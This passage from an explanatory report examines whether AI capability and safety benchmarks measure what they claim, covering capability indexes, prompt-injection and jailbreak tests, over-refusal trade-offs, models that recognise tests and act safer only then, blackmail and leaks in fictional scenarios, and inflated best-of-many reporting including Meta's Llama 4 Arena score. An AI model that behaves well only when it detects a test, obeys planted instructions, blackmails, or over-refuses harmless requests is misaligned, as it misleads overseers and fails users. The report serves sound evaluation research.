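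The shape of the curve is another assumption. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two versions fitted about equally well. Their R² values (the share of variation explained) were 0.86 and 0.87, and predicted scores typically differed from actual scores by about 10 percentage points in both. The data therefore don't show which curve is right, although the choice affects how large an improvement looks. Lewis makes a related objection by comparing the ECI to IQ. An increase in IQ from 85 to 100 equals one from 115 to 130 only because of how psychologists constructed the scale.

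### Predicting tests a model hasn't taken

Krumdick and colleagues argue that a measure of ability should be judged by how well it predicts performance on other tasks. They fitted an item response model with three abilities, one of which affects every item, to 55 of the models in WILD. Each of the other ten models then answered a few items, with software choosing each new item based on the model's earlier answers. From 16 items, the researchers could predict a model's scores on 112 tasks it hadn't taken, with a mean error of less than 7 percentage points, averaged over 20 random splits of the models.

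Part of that error was unavoidable because each score came from 128 items. If a model would get 70% of all such items right, a forecast of exactly 70% would still miss its measured score by about 3 points on average.

The results also help show when one number is enough. With items chosen in advance, a single ability predicted about as well as three on tests of up to about 32 items. With 128 items chosen adaptively, the three-ability version was more accurate on every task. In the 16-item test, the hardest model to predict was a small version of Qwen2-Math, which its developer built for mathematics. Epoch AI similarly warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

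The tasks were "unseen" only in that the new model's answers to them were missing. The 55 models used for fitting had already taken all the tasks, so the researchers knew how hard each item was and which abilities it drew on. Predicting a new model's results on familiar tests is useful, but it is easier than predicting results on a new kind of test. WILD also consists mainly of short questions with clear answers, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy when the model used reasoning.

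Smola studied the related problem of how to pick a few benchmarks that predict the rest. His preferred method picks them so that each remaining benchmark correlates strongly with at least one of those chosen. He then predicted the remaining scores of models he had not used to choose the benchmarks. In this table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than using the average of earlier models.

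| Data | Models × benchmarks | Share of scores available | R² from five chosen | R² from five random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Five MMLU subjects chosen by the method predict scores on the other 52 very well, but so do five chosen at random, because all 57 are similar. The method failed on BenchPress, a collection of scores from papers and developers' model descriptions that is closer to the data behind a public index. Correlations in the training data suggested that a second selection rule would have an R² of 0.756 on BenchPress, but the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than predicting the average score every time.

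The failure probably results more from sparse data than from anything about general ability. Smola's method requires the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, and 49 benchmarks form 1,176 pairs. BenchPress has fewer than 1,400 scores for estimating them. Ho and colleagues had a similar number of scores but estimated only 253 quantities, which is a practical advantage of assuming a single ability.

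Other methods do better on BenchPress. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports an error 23% lower than a standard method's when up to 15 of a model's scores were available. The standard method had done little better than using the average. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which introduced BenchPress, predicts missing scores from an overall level, an adjustment for each model and each benchmark, and two additional patterns of strengths and weaknesses. A leading language model could also predict many of the missing scores, but its advantage depended on having the names of the models and benchmarks, so some of its accuracy probably came from what it had memorized about them.

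Smola's most important result for an index of general capability may be that when he left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection process, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly picked ones did. A set of benchmarks that predicts well within the tested range may therefore not predict well beyond it.

### Predicting outcomes outside benchmarks

Most people who look at a capability index want to know something about work. Krumdick and colleagues point out that researchers can check a narrow test, such as a software benchmark, against the behaviour it is meant to measure, but there is no obvious behaviour to check an index of general ability against.

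Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so combining benchmarks seems to have helped. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but with only about ten models.

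On the fitted line, a gain of 0.2 capability units corresponds to roughly double the time horizon. This makes the scale easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence about real work because METR's horizons come from another set of tests, mostly software tasks. The comparison included only about 26 models, leaving about ten for the check. Both measures also rise over time, so, as with the earlier problem of release dates, an index could pass this test largely by separating old models from new ones.

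Ho and colleagues' second check is that the rankings broadly match users' experience. This would catch an absurd index, but users' impressions are vague and may have been shaped by published benchmark results. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks are rarely designed to capture real-world complexity.

A more convincing study would compare models released within a few months of each other. It would record their index values first, then measure an outcome that someone cares about, such as the share of code changes that maintainers accept without rework. It would test whether the index predicts that outcome better than release date, price or the single most relevant benchmark. A software company would have little reason to use an index that predicted accepted code no better than one coding test.

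### Shared ability or shared training

Benchmark scores can be correlated for reasons other than a common ability. Developers may train their models for all the popular kinds of test at once, or the training data may contain answers to many benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, which they do because customers want all of them.

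Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Smola's results are also weak evidence for it. His methods usually predicted a family of related models less well when the data used to choose benchmarks included no models from that family, as we would expect if some of the correlation came from how particular developers train their models.

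Contamination is a less convincing explanation when it affects only one benchmark, because leaked answers raise a model's score on that benchmark but not on the others, which weakens the correlation between them. When Smola simulated this, his two best methods never picked the inflated benchmark among their first five. Leaks across many benchmarks would be harder to detect because they could raise all the scores together. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage on the benchmarks that developers report, although that comparison has limits.

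The best reply to the objection is that an index can be useful whichever explanation is right. If developers keep working on everything that customers ask for, a higher score will still tend to go with better performance on those tasks. But if scores rise together only because developers train for many tasks, a higher score is no reason to expect the same improvement on a task that nobody has trained for. The evidence so far supports a claim about the kinds of task that developers and benchmark authors already care about, but not yet the stronger claim that the ECI measures an ability to handle anything new.

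Epoch proposes testing a model on something unusual that couldn't have been in its training data, and seeing whether the results follow the general factor. Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also attract attention when the leading models do badly on them, so the best-known "unusual" tests may make the general factor look weaker than it is.

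### Why the leader's score is the least certain

A test is most informative about a model that gets around half of it right. Near the ceiling, where scores barely change with capability, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated capability. Under Epoch's noise assumption, and if we know the benchmark's difficulty and slope, the standard error of a capability estimate from one benchmark is approximately

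2σ / (α × √(μ(1 − μ)))

where μ is the expected score, α the slope and σ the noise level. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.05, chosen for illustration, this gives:

| Expected score | Standard error in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 2.2 |
| 98% | 3.4 |
| 99% | 4.8 |

More tests help only if they are hard enough. Suppose a mid-ranking model scores 50% on ten equally steep and equally noisy benchmarks, while the leader scores 98% on eight of them and 50% on the other two. The leader's standard error would be almost twice as large. Very weak models have the same problem when they score near zero, but plenty of easier benchmarks already exist for them, whereas somebody has to write harder ones for the leader.

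Benchmark errors can also distort capability estimates more when scores are near the ceiling. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the ECI formula converts that score to a capability about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty, no matter how much more capable the model is.

New, hard tests bring a different uncertainty. If the leading model scores 50% on a new benchmark and every other model scores close to zero, the leader's capability is estimated to equal the benchmark's difficulty. But nobody knows that difficulty precisely, because the other models' scores show only that the test is much too hard for them. If the fit overestimates the difficulty, as Ho and colleagues suspect it does for the newest benchmarks, it may also overestimate the leader's capability. The estimate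 becomes firmer once several models score in the middle range on both the new test and older ones, but by then another model may be in the lead.

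## Testing whether a safety score measures safety

A safety benchmark may test whether a model refuses a dangerous request, ignores a planted instruction or answers truthfully. More capable models may do better on such tests simply because they understand the questions better. A developer could then train a larger model, do nothing new to make it safer, and still report a higher safety score.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how common this is in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They gave each model a general capability score, then correlated these scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark. A safety benchmark with a correlation near 1 adds little information beyond what capability tests provide. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the study found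 that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability.

Their own study, of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, supports this for some kinds of safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks of other safety concepts, though the average size of the correlation differed by only 0.04. The direction also varied, with benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour correlating negatively with capability. One of these benchmarks, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a model that knows more science tends to score as less safe.

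On WMDP, Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, so it could get at most 33% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that knows the answers but withholds them could therefore get the same score as one that knows almost nothing, even though the two would pose very different risks if someone found a way around the refusals.

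### When capability makes a model safer

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability, because some safe behaviour takes ability. For example, an assistant that reads email has to notice when an instruction in a message comes from a stranger rather than its user. An assistant that reads better may notice this more often. If capability causes the safe behaviour, a valid test of that behaviour should correlate with capability.

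The correlation between safety and capability scores matters more for some claims than for others. A company choosing an email assistant wants to know how often it will obey planted instructions, and doesn't need to know whether a low rate comes from safety training or general ability. But a developer who claims that a new training method made its models safer has to show that safety improved more than it would have from greater capability alone.

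Researchers can examine the second kind of claim with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related after allowing for a third. If a safety test and an outcome have a correlation of r, and their correlations with capability are a and b, the partial correlation is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.50 and a = b = 0.70, the result is 0.02. The test still predicts the outcome, but it adds almost nothing to a prediction based on capability.

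If better reading makes the email assistant safer, controlling for capability also removes a real part of its safety from the comparison. The result depends on how the researcher measures capability, since a test of factual knowledge may miss skill at planning or using tools.

### Whether one agent-safety score can replace another

A developer building an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, might compare candidate models on a single safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one agent-safety score can stand in for another when ranking models. Following Kane, they assessed this use of the scores, not the benchmarks themselves. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so disagreement between them doesn't make any of them invalid.

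In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' past actions and judges whether each is safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model obeys malicious instructions planted in the output of its tools. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks, and its safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets. Wang and colleagues ran the official versions of these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, of which 18 had usable results on all three. They also ran a fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, on only five models, too few to draw conclusions.

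The table shows six of the 18 models, with ranks in brackets. Higher scores indicate greater safety. The R-Judge column shows specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labeled safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1) | 0.04 (18) | 0.32 (17) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4) | 0.97 (1) | 0.87 (6) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 (5) | 0.94 (2) | 0.88 (5) |
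| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13) | 0.79 (6) | 0.94 (1) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 (15) | 0.80 (5) | 0.34 (16) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 (joint 17) | 0.50 (14) | 0.81 (9) |

A developer who chose a model by AgentHarm alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which is last or next to last on the other two benchmarks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model's high score may partly reflect incompetence. On InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 outputs were usable, and its score of 0.32 is the share of those in which it resisted the attack. Counting the unusable outputs as safe would raise the score to 0.74, while counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 0.12.

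Chance in the choice of items probably doesn't explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues split each of the three benchmarks in half at random, the two halves ranked the models very similarly, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.96 for each full benchmark. But they ran each model only once per benchmark, so they couldn't measure variation between runs.

A safety study that tests only a few models can also easily find a trade-off that doesn't exist. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless actions were worse at declining harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

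### A safety score for always saying "unsafe"

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 52.7%, for an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

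Llama-3.1-8B came close to this strategy. It labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe, and its other results imply that it caught nearly all the unsafe ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. o3-mini had almost the same F1, 0.702, but it labeled 97% of the safe records correctly and caught only a little over half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, separates the two models, at 0.52 for Llama and 0.76 for o3-mini.

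The choice of metric also decides whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Wang and colleagues measured capability with a composite of MMLU, a knowledge test, and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These are R-Judge's correlations with each part of the composite:

| R-Judge metric | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

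F1 and balanced accuracy rise when a model catches more unsafe actions, which probably takes understanding, whereas specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels safe. A critic could cite the F1 figures to argue that R-Judge mostly measures capability, and a defender could cite specificity in response. But specificity is no better as a headline score, because a program that labeled every record "safe" would get a perfect result.

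The evidence on the other two benchmarks is weaker. In an exploratory principal component analysis, InjecAgent scores rose with scores on the two capability tests, while AgentHarm safety scores fell. AgentHarm's direction reversed when the researchers left out Meta's models, which include Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-based version of the analysis produced no factor clearly stronger than random data would.

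### Comparing safety scores with other behaviour

Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmarks with three outside measures. The first was a model's success on 40 multi-turn retail tasks from τ²-bench. The second was how often it avoided blackmail or information leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it responded to 50 forbidden prompts under three published "jailbreak" templates, which word requests to get past a model's refusals.

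For each comparison, the researchers ranked the models, estimated how much of each ranking the capability composite could explain, and correlated the unexplained parts. The composite's own row shows ordinary correlations.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
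| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The only clear relationship after the adjustment is between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, at +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is convergent evidence about that behaviour but little evidence about safety in general. The comparison also covers only models that could complete AgentHarm. Two models had no usable result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90.

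The weak correlations elsewhere don't prove that the scores are unrelated to these outcomes. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate but useful relationship.

The capability row is relevant to the *Safetywashing* argument. More capable models completed more ordinary tasks but were more likely to blackmail or leak, and capability had almost no relationship with resistance to jailbreaks. The link with blackmail and leaks may not be stable. In a larger group of 40 models that included newer ones, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and there wasn't enough data to tell whether the change was real or due to chance.

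Models with similar capability also behaved very differently. Among the more capable models in the larger group, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, and scores for resisting jailbreaks ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Differences between developers accounted for much of this variation. This result would be hard to explain if the safety tests measured only general capability. It doesn't show that safety training caused the differences, because developers differ in many ways and MMLU and GPQA don't measure skill at acting as an agent.

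### Whether tests of the same safety concept agree

Desai and colleagues studied groups of benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based on what its creators said it measured. They removed four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

They then applied convergent and discriminant validity to groups of benchmarks, because few, if any, individual benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a standard. Benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly (convergence), and more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do (discrimination).

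Safety benchmarks did worse than capability benchmarks on convergence. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capability concepts. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap between safety and capability was larger among newer models, at 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones. Capability benchmarks failed on discrimination, because tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as well as with each other.

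Agreement between benchmarks often depended more on their format than on their subject. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to agree with each other, and after controlling for this, testing the same concept no longer predicted agreement. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-form tests of refusal. Replacing the default judge model on four of the benchmarks barely changed this result. The agreement among model-graded benchmarks may come as much from their free-form answers as from the judge.

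Similarly, scores for race and gender bias on the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A company's "gender bias" score from one test may therefore mostly reflect how its model handles that test's style of question.

One widely reported bias score, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, may mainly measure reasoning. A typical BBQ question describes two people who go to the gym and asks which one is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks one of them might be relying on a stereotype, but it might also be reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ was the only one of their bias benchmarks that they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

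Low agreement between safety tests isn't always a fault. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, combines five signs that needn't correlate, because each matters for the baby's health. Safety may also consist of separate properties, such as protecting personal data and refusing to help with weapons. Low agreement is more worrying between two tests meant to measure the same narrow behaviour.

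### Averaging tests that point in opposite directions

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between scores on refusal benchmarks and scores on over-refusal benchmarks. Higher scores are better on both, so a high over-refusal score means that the model refuses few safe requests. The negative correlation therefore means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones.

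The trade-off was weaker among models released from October 2024 onwards (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51). Developers may have become better at teaching models to tell harmful requests from safe ones. The pattern also doesn't hold for every safety test. Wang and colleagues found practically no relationship between safety on AgentHarm and refusal of safe prompts in a group of 17 models.

Scores on these opposing tests can cancel out when averaged. In this invented example, tests 1 and 2 measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and test 3 measures the share of safe requests that it answers.

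| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Average with test 3 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 85.0 |
| Moderate | 80 | 75 | 60 | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| Lenient | 60 | 60 | 95 | 71.7 | 41.7 |

The three models behave very differently but have the same average. With real scores, small errors would decide their ranking. If test 3 is reversed, so that it gives the share of safe requests refused, the averages span 43 points.

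Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found this effect in real data. They fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and studied how the benchmarks were related across 134 AI models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering safe requests, were −0.67 and −0.77. The mean of the three correlations is −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes the two negative correlations positive and raises the mean to +0.78.

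The researchers also checked how well 25 items, chosen to suit each model, could recover the models' ranking on the full average. The short and full rankings correlated at 0.79 for the raw average and 0.96 with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Reversing it scores all three tests in the same direction, so almost every item gives evidence about the same tendency. In the raw average, most of that tendency cancels out, and the short test can measure only the smaller differences that remain.

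The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it measures how strict a model is about refusing. If a fourth model in the invented example refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all safe ones, it might score 95, 90 and 95. Its raw average would be 93.3, the highest of the four. Its reversed average would be 63.3, below both the strict and moderate models. A model that refused everything would have a reversed average of 100.

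Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a composite of conflicting tests incoherent, which seems too strong if the publisher wants to reward models for telling harmful and safe requests apart. The raw average does rise as models get better at this, though it needs more items and carefully chosen weights. This composite has two tests of harmful requests and one of safe requests, so a model that refused everything would score 66.7 and one that answered everything would score 33.3. Publishing separate rates for harmful and safe requests keeps the results from cancelling out and avoids a hidden choice of weights.

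A single safety score has the same problem on a larger scale. Across all eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' estimated abilities and three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. The evidence for more than one factor is strong, but some of their statistical criteria supported two factors rather than three. The names only summarise which benchmarks were grouped together.

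### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can also mislead because a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share k of test cases, always behaves safely in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its failure rate in real use is then:

failure rate in the test / (1 − k)

A model that fails 3% of test cases, but never one it recognises as a test, would fail 6% of the time in real use if it recognised half of the test cases and 30% if it recognised nine-tenths. The assumption is extreme, because a model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour at all, but the example shows why the recognition rate matters most when a safety score is very good.

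A model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and then carry on as usual, so counting how often it writes that it may be in a test doesn't fully show how test awareness affects its score. For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore also looked for signs of unstated test awareness in the model's internal activity and ran experiments that suppressed those signals. If a model behaves worse when the signals are suppressed, its original score may have depended partly on recognising the test. The comparison is imperfect because the intervention could also impair other parts of the model's reasoning.

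Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect altered behaviour from answers alone. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then tested them on 196 usable items from HarmBench. In some runs the instruction to be cautious applied throughout, and in others it applied only in one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared.

One detection method looks for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because these looked like the normal behaviour of a stricter model. A second method, which compares a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of those runs. Together,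 the two methods caught at least 94% of each kind of run.

These are good results for models following a simple prompt. The researchers didn't test models trained to avoid detection, which could be much harder to catch. The comparison with an earlier estimate also depends on the model having behaved normally the first time. A model that recognised both tests and was equally cautious in each would show no change.

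### Predicting behaviour in real use

People who rely on a safety score usually want it to predict how a model will behave after release, but none of these studies directly tests whether it does. The outside measures in the agent-safety audit are also tests, and one of them uses fictional scenarios. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a short test can reproduce a full benchmark's results without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

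Rare failures are especially hard to predict. If a model passes all of n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. A perfect result on 1,000 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

The kind of study proposed earlier for capability indexes could also test safety scores, with incidents per million tasks as the outcome. It would have to compare models on similar work, because companies may give a more capable model harder tasks and wider access to their systems. That model could then cause more incidents even if it behaves better in any given situation.

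A better alignment score doesn't necessarily mean less risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "the best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date" on almost every available measure, yet rated its risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was so capable, particularly in cybersecurity, that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does four times as much damage each time, its expected harm doubles. It would still score better on a test that counts failures without weighting them by severity.

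For the same release, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. An early version passed and became available to staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later reported that internal use had exposed problems in its safety processes, and described a few problematic actions by early versions. This suggests that passing a review is weak evidence about rare behaviour, which may appear only after many hours of real work, though one case can't establish how often such reviews miss something.

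A developer's risk rating is also a kind of forecast, so readers can check it against later events. A rating such as "very low" is hard to check unless the developer also says how many incidents it expects and how serious they might be. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a higher risk rating because the model was more capable, which doesn't show that Anthropic's earlier tests had failed. But if a developer raised a rating because of incidents that its tests should have anticipated, that would be direct evidence that the tests had predicted poorly.

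## Reporting the best of many runs or model versions

The checks described so far assume that a published score comes from one version of a model, tested once. Developers usually have several versions near the end of training, each trained with slightly different data or settings. If a developer tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if every test was fair.

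### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, and each score has a standard error of s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher score will on average be about 0.56s above their true score. The higher score equals the average of the two, which is unbiased, plus half the gap between them, and the expected gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s.

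With k versions, the chance that every error falls below x standard errors is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error does. Working out the mean of the highest score from this distribution gives:

expected best score = true score + c(k) × s

The multiplier c(k) depends only on the number of versions. On a test with 500 items, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The best of ten such versions will on average score about 73.2%.

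| Versions tested | c(k) | Gain if errors are independent | Gain if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The last column is more realistic because the versions are tested on the same 500 items and tend to fail on the same ones. If the items happen to be hard, all the scores drop together. Only the part of the error that differs between versions inflates the best score, so with a correlation of ρ, the gain is c(k) × s × √(1 − ρ).

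Reporting the best of many results also makes failure rates on safety tests look too low. If ten versions each fail 3% of the time and a developer tests each on 1,000 cases, the lowest of the ten measured failure rates will average about 2.2% if the errors are independent.

In practice some versions really are better than others, so choosing the top scorer finds a better model on average. Suppose the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the standard error is still 2.05 points. The best of ten will score about 3.5 points above the group's average, but only 0.7 points of that lead are real. With 5,000 items instead of 500, it would score about 1.8 points above the average, and 1.3 points of that lead would be real. A bigger test therefore reduces the inflation and improves the choice. When the runs all come from one unchanged model, there is no better version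 to find, so the developer should publish their average.

### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, in April 2025. Its announcement, which thezvi reproduces, advertised a rating of 1417 on Arena (then called LMArena or Chatbot Arena) for "an experimental chat version". According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Maverick rose to second place, which confused users who had tried the model and found it worse than some lower-ranked ones. These users had a different version from the one on Arena, which a Meta spokesperson described to TechCrunch as a chat-optimised experiment, according to The Technology Express' *Meta’s Vanilla Maverick AI Lags In Chat Benchmark*.

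Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head results. It said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then tested the version that people could download, which was in 32nd place by 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

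The Decoder cautions that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may sound worse than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the released model as 15th of 101 at the time on Epoch AI's index, which measures something different. The fall also doesn't measure the bias in the table above, because Arena had tested two different models and much of the gap probably came from tuning one of them to voters' tastes. Meta disclosed that the score of 1417 belonged to an experimental version, but a reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily have missed this.

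In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in those involved.

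The public record establishes that Meta advertised an Arena score from a version it hadn't released. LeCun's statement suggests that it did something similar on other benchmarks. His account deserves weight because he was a senior insider, but he was also leaving to start his own company, and he didn't specify the benchmarks or the size of the effect in the quoted remarks. Fortune (2026) was less cautious, writing when Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, that the company had been caught manipulating benchmark results in the past. It made its favourable view of the new model conditional on independent tests.

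Picking the best version separately for each benchmark inflates the average score more than picking one version for all of them. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions and four 500-item benchmarks, with independent errors. If it picks the version with the best average, that average will be about 1.6 points too high, because errors on the four tests partly cancel. If it picks the best version for each test, the average will be 3.2 points too high, and no single version will have achieved all four scores.

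### Private testing before release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how many versions developers tried on Arena before choosing one to publish. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under anonymous labels. They attributed 27 of these to Meta, all tested just before the Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. They also found 16 Meta models on Arena's separate vision leaderboard, for a Meta total of 43. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

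The paper's estimate of the gain from private testing is less reliable than its count of the models. Singh and colleagues simulated a group of versions with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating. They report in the summary that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula above, the standard deviation of the ratings would have to be about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. The estimated gain depends almost entirely on how much the simulated versions differ.

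In a small experiment on the real site, they also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different labels. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, which the company considered similarly strong, got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the intervals around the first pair of ratings overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. If the stated margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two ratings exploits that noise.

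LMArena also argued that the paper had chosen the spread in its simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each version receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its share of wins has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The best of 50 equally good versions would then gain about 14 points by chance.

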